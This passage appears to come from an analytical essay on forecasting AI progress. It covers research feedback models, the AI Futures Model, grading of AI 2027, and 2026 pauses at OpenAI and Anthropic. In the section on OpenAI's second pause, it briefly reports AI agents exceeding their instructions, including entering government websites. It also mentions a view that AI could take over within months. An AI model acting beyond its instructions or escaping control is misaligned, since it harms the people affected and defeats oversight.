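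Even if AI did not cause the acceleration, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up. That strengthens the last link. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but remains uncertain.

Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them can be roughly compared with the 15% threshold. The estimates rose from fourfold in April 2026 to twelvefold in October, while Anthropic's capability scores were rising by about 29 points a year. That is about 8% more labour for each point, or about 4% more effort if labour is half of what research needs. The loop would then be self-sustaining only if the return to research were about four, at the top of Eth and Davidson's range. The polls are unreliable and Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's, but if staff exaggerated, the true gain would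 be even smaller. So AI can double the rate of progress while the loop is still well below the point where it would keep accelerating without more chips or staff.

### The AI Futures Model and its forerunner

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines these parts in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The simulation tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute produces better AI coders, which use a limited supply of experiment compute to improve software efficiency. This raises effective compute again.

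An important milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute this takes. The forecasters first estimated this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternative methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

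They prefer uplift and explain it with a model that has three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI makes engineers twice as fast today (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of the numbers affects the result.

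| Assumption changed | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |

The choice of endpoint, the main weakness of the time-horizon method, hardly matters here. Today's uplift matters most, and it is estimated from surveys and a trial that many developers avoided. The five-month doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys. After a correction for an unusually strong model, the surveys implied about 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the gain was growing more slowly. This part of the model extrapolates a trend in a different data series. The simulation uses the feedback equation only to work out how faster coding changes the rest of research.

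All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each method rests on trends from the same few years and companies. The forecasters also changed the simulation so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made very fast accelerations less likely. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumptions most affect the result.

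The model's forerunner had a more serious flaw. It supported AI 2027, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025, and it extrapolated time horizons at an 80% success rate from a starting point of 15 minutes. On one of its two main curves, to which each forecaster gave a probability of about 40%, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who went through the published code showed what this implies. The doubling times add up to

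4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

and no more, however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or at 15 billionths of a second.

The accelerating curve also greatly reduced the effect of a disagreement between the forecasters. One thought that a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of six weeks, and another thought ten years. Time horizons would reach these thresholds more than two years apart if they doubled steadily every 4.5 months, but less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve. The 10% behind this curve was a fixed number with no range around it, and the forecasters had little evidence for it. Time horizons had grown faster in 2024, but a lasting shift to faster but steady exponential growth would explain that equally well.

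Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and later gave the 10% a range. The feedback equation can also produce infinite software in finite time, as the column for r = 1.25 shows, but its acceleration depends on r, which people can estimate and which may turn out to be below 1. The forerunner's accelerating curve did not depend on a parameter that could be checked in this way.

### Which parameters would survive automation

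Lucas objected to equations whose parameters depended on the policy in force when economists estimated them. These growth models face a similar objection, because every parameter in them comes from a period when people did most of the research and compute was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of effort so that they can use data on human inputs to calibrate AI inputs.

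The exponent β is the parameter most likely to stay the same once AI does the research, since the difficulty of improving an algorithm further presumably doesn't depend on who is working on it. But the historical estimates may still understate that difficulty. Each time companies moved to a larger scale of compute, researchers could look for easy improvements that nobody had tried at that scale, and Eth and Davidson point out that this would stop if compute stopped growing. Consistent with this, algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, according to work cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

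They also suggest the opposite explanation, which is closer to Lucas's argument. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other methods, and the old figures would understate what they could find.

The exponent λ is less likely to stay the same once AI systems do the research, because it partly reflects how well people coordinate. Copies of one AI system could share everything they know, which would raise λ, but they might also all have the same ideas, which would lower it. Data on human researchers can't show which effect is larger.

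The relative weights of labour and compute are the least safe parameters to hold constant. Cunningham and colleagues set each input's weight equal to its share of spending, which is reasonable while prices are stable. But if thinking cannot easily replace experiments, multiplying labour alone by ten cuts its weight from 50% to 9%. A forecaster who kept the old 50% would greatly overestimate the value of the next improvement in AI researchers.

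Even the method of estimating r assumes the old regime, because dividing software growth by effort growth gives the right answer only when both have been steady for some time. If r is 1 and effort suddenly starts to grow twice as fast, software growth takes time to catch up. The ratio is 0.5 at first, and an economist would conclude that the feedback was weak just as it was becoming important. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold if AI begins to drive its own progress, and they list measurement outside steady growth as future work.

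The link from compute to capability seems more likely to hold. ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, and automating research would not obviously change that relationship. However, the assumption that an algorithmic gain raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute may fail.

The effect of each capability point on research effort will almost certainly change, because it depends on which tasks AI can do and how companies organise the work around it. Whitfill and Cunningham regard it as the most uncertain link in the loop, but it is also the only link a company can measure again with every new model. The best way to measure it would be a trial in which some teams get the new model and others keep the old one for a few weeks. A company that ran such a trial on each release would see whether the gain per point was approaching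 15%, without relying on estimates from before automation.

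## The record of AI forecasters, and the effect of deliberate slowdowns

Most of the dates that growth models produce are still in the future, but some older forecasts about AI can now be checked. Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI and other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

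One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. The institute later found that, across this question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

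The four failures were related, because language models improved on all four tests for much the same reasons. The participants overestimated how quickly some climate technologies would get cheaper, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so, where assuming that things will go on as before usually works. That habit may have hurt their forecasts here.

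In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts. This is the right design for testing whether people revise their forecasts in predictable ways, but most of the questions concern 2027, 2030 or later, so few can be scored yet.

### Kurzweil's missing growth

Forecasts of a technological break are much older than AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration. Adams later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

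The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known modern version of this forecast. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve. He expects overall progress to keep growing exponentially in this way until human and machine intelligence merge in the 2040s.

In 2001 Kurzweil also forecast that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, the rate the Federal Reserve treated as the safe limit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

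Kurzweil's explanation is that national accounts leave out most of the value of free digital products. He cites an estimate that Facebook added about $8 billion, its revenue, to measured American output, while the time people spent on it was worth $230 billion. His explanation has some merit, but growth missing from the accounts can't be checked against them, and FAI adds that it can't pay down government debt. A simpler explanation is that each tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to buyers than the one before. Computers did keep improving, so the weak step in the forecast was the assumption that better technology would bring faster growth.

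### Economists on strong AI

Economists now make the opposite assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents chose among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers cut years of work to months or days.

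Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%. The combined probability of the two ranged from 55% among superforecasters to 62% among AI experts. All the groups had the same median forecast for American growth, 2.5% a year. The working paper on the survey, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

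The economists' median forecast of 2.5% growth doesn't show what they expected if AI progressed rapidly, because a small chance of a very different future hardly moves a median. The survey asked separately about a rapid scenario, in which machines outdo people at most tasks, and the median forecast was 3.5%. That would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, but it is only about the rate that Kurzweil in 2001 thought the economy would soon exceed. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

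The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. This argument relies on evidence from the old regime, and in the eighteenth century the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out much lower rates of growth.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how fast AI will improve. Evidence about AI systems will therefore settle only part of the dispute. Evidence on the software task is arriving early. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and at a doubling time of 131 days it would have reached 40 working hours by about October. However, this time horizon is measured at only a 50% success rate,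 and the moderate scenario also requires household robots and partly autonomous research laboratories.

Output data will be slow to show a break in growth. FAI fitted a textbook time-series model to recent American growth and found that a single quarter of 10% annualized growth would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter of 5% would not. Suppose growth rises permanently by one percentage point and quarterly figures vary by about two points around their average. Someone who starts with the economists' 14% chance of a break would need about 15 quarters of data, nearly four years, to reach even odds that one had occurred.

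### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest argument for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own speed, and the later ones can move only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory.

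Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmark scores measure usefulness well. A model that passes a bar exam can do the part of a lawyer's work that is easiest to test. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to collect real-world experience slowly, as the makers of driverless cars did. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or institutions, and more capable AI can't speed those up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

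Rapid sales are some evidence against this. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) note in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that buying a tool is the quick part of adoption and that output per worker is a better test.

Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies. A laboratory that trains a new model can use it to help build the next one within days, without needing a regulator's approval or having to persuade sceptical customers, and the results are often easy to check. The doubling of progress that METR estimated was at one of these companies, Anthropic. If it continues, AI capability could break from its past trend while the economy grows for years at the ordinary rate that the economists expect.

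### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by calculating how fast each quantity had moved as a fraction of the predicted speed.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
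| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company is valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The first forecast was clearly too high. The score started at 72% and rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. In a separate survey, forecasters also overestimated the best score at the end of 2025, predicting 88% when it was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

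Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to group the predictions into categories first, which gives between 58% and 66%, while a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. One prediction scores either 104% or 66%, because their published chart of time horizons contained an error and the corrected curve was less steep.

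In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 the estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at between 70% and 90%.

In the February grading, the amount by which AI speeds up software research was clearly behind schedule. Nine months later, the same group concluded that this measure was five months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 had therefore overestimated progress on a familiar benchmark and, if METR is right about Anthropic, underestimated it on this measure, which mattered most to its story.

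### Which way the revisions went

The group revises its dates several times a year. The last row of the table is for a different milestone, so its dates aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Published in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
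| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. It is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo had previously expected it around the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast changed more, since in August he expected even the Automated Coder to be more than three years away.

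All three revisions moved the same way, as an adaptive forecaster's would, whereas the direction of rational revisions should be unpredictable. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The two columns aren't separate evidence, because both forecasters read the same reports and talk to each other. The run is also weaker evidence with 2025 included, when the group moved its dates later. ryan_greenblatt made a similar correction in August 2025, after a year in which very fast progress had seemed possible but did not happen.

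Forecasts of dates also behave differently from the inflation forecasts to which economists apply this test. Suppose a milestone always has a 2% chance of arriving each month, so the average wait is 50 months. In 98% of months nothing happens, and the expected date moves one month later. In the other 2% the milestone arrives, 49 months sooner than expected. These changes average zero, but a rational forecaster will move the date later in nearly every month. Repeated moves to an earlier date would require new evidence that the milestone is closer.

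There was plenty of news in 2026, but the forecasters may not have fully taken it into account each time. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. METR's trend since 2024 implied about 2.9 months. Measured against that figure, Kokotajlo closed 58% of the gap and Lifland 39%, which looks like the adaptive rule with λ around one half. Anyone who trusted that trend could have predicted further cuts. Measured against the trend since 2023, which implied 4.3 months, they had already moved about as far as they should. Whether they updated enough therefore depends on which stretch of data one thinks belongs to the current regime.

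The size of the November revision is more informative than its direction. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This implies that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation. The result suggests that the simulation's range was too narrow, though one surprise can't prove it.

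### Treating an estimate as a fact

After the surprise, the group used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One extends the recent pace in a straight line and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Another extends Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the existing simulation in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matches METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027.

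That last step treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The surviving histories come from the extreme end of the original range, so any error in METR's figure has a large effect on the date. Suppose the true speed-up is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2, with a prior probability of 96%. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when the speed-up is 1.7, the report raises the probability of 1.7 from 4% to 29%, which is still far from certain.

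The 4% came from a model that may have been wrong, so a forecaster could reasonably give it less weight than this example does. It also helped when the group required the histories to match a second fact, a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because many of the discarded histories had been accelerating too quickly.

Others also reacted to METR's heavily redacted report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who had made the best-known case for smooth progress, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Both were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it. Mowshowitz also reports that many sceptics remain.

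### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of fast AI progress can speed that progress up. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first because the winner would gain so much. On this account, expecting transformative AI gives companies and governments a reason to race to build it.

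The same forecast can also persuade people to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow it.

Then the companies began to slow down voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its development over safety for the first time. The company had concluded that an unreleased model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its written policy required a pause.

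A second pause, of OpenAI's most advanced models, ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It followed cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

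In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to an announcement by Dario Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and governance of the overall pace. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

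These decisions make forecasts harder to score. If a forecast of 2027 alarms people into a slowdown and the milestone arrives in 2029, the forecast will look wrong even though it had the effect its authors wanted. The AI Futures Project therefore makes its dates conditional on no large deliberate slowdown. That is the right way to state them, but nobody will be able to check them if a large slowdown occurs.

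### How much the slowdowns delay

The group has also estimated how the measures would change its forecast dates. The table combines figures from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the group's simulation. The broader milestone in the third column is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

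| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to the broader milestone | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The six-week pretraining delay has the smallest effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the simulation slightly understates the true delay. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the postponed run will use those improvements when it starts. Two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to losing about 6% of the research the company would have done in those weeks.

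Repeating the wait for every model delays progress more than a single wait, since each model starts contributing to its successor later. But the older model is only slightly less capable than the new one and does most of the same work in the meantime. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of models before the dangerous level. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

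Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still be a tiny part of the many years that Lifland estimates might be needed to make superintelligence safe.

Amodei has also compared the waiting period to a control rod. In Fermi's reactor, a control rod absorbed neutrons and so lowered k, the number that determined whether the reaction grew. A waiting period lengthens the time between generations of AI models but barely changes how much each generation improves the next. It would therefore prevent the ever-shorter doubling times of the extreme growth models, but it would not make a self-sustaining loop die out.

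These estimates are rough, because they come from a simulation whose August version gave a very low probability to what METR later reported. They are more useful for ranking the measures than for estimating delays in days. Under almost any assumptions about the strength of the loop, a longer wait is more effective than a shorter one, and a wait that applies to every model is more effective than postponing one training run.

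### Credible slowdowns

The effect of a deliberate slowdown, like that of the currency stabilisations of the 1920s, depends partly on whether people think it will last. This comparison is an inference from the two histories and does not appear in either set of sources. Austria's reform was hard to reverse because of a foreign commissioner, and Germany's because the Rentenbank refused the government more credit. The Reichsbank's defence of the mark in early 1923 had no such backing and failed.

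By that standard, the voluntary pauses are weak commitments. OpenAI's August pause followed a rule it had written in advance, which strengthens the commitment somewhat, but the company can rewrite the rule. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment. Neither company has yet had to maintain a pause while a competitor released a clearly better model, which would be the nearest equivalent to the Rentenbank's refusal.

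A law would be harder to reverse. Amodei's proposal would let a government agency block training that poses an unacceptable risk, so its credibility would depend on how the agency used that discretion. He opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China.

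Credibility affects AI development more slowly and less directly than it affects a currency. Belief in a currency supports its value within days. A belief that AI development will slow can change training runs only through decisions by investors, companies and governments, and much of the investment is in data centres that take years to build.

A believable promise by one company to pause could even encourage a rival to speed up, because the rival would have a chance to overtake it. Amodei instead expects responsible practices to spread, because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. Both major companies slowed down within a few months of each other in 2026, which fits his view, but they were also responding to the same incidents and warnings.
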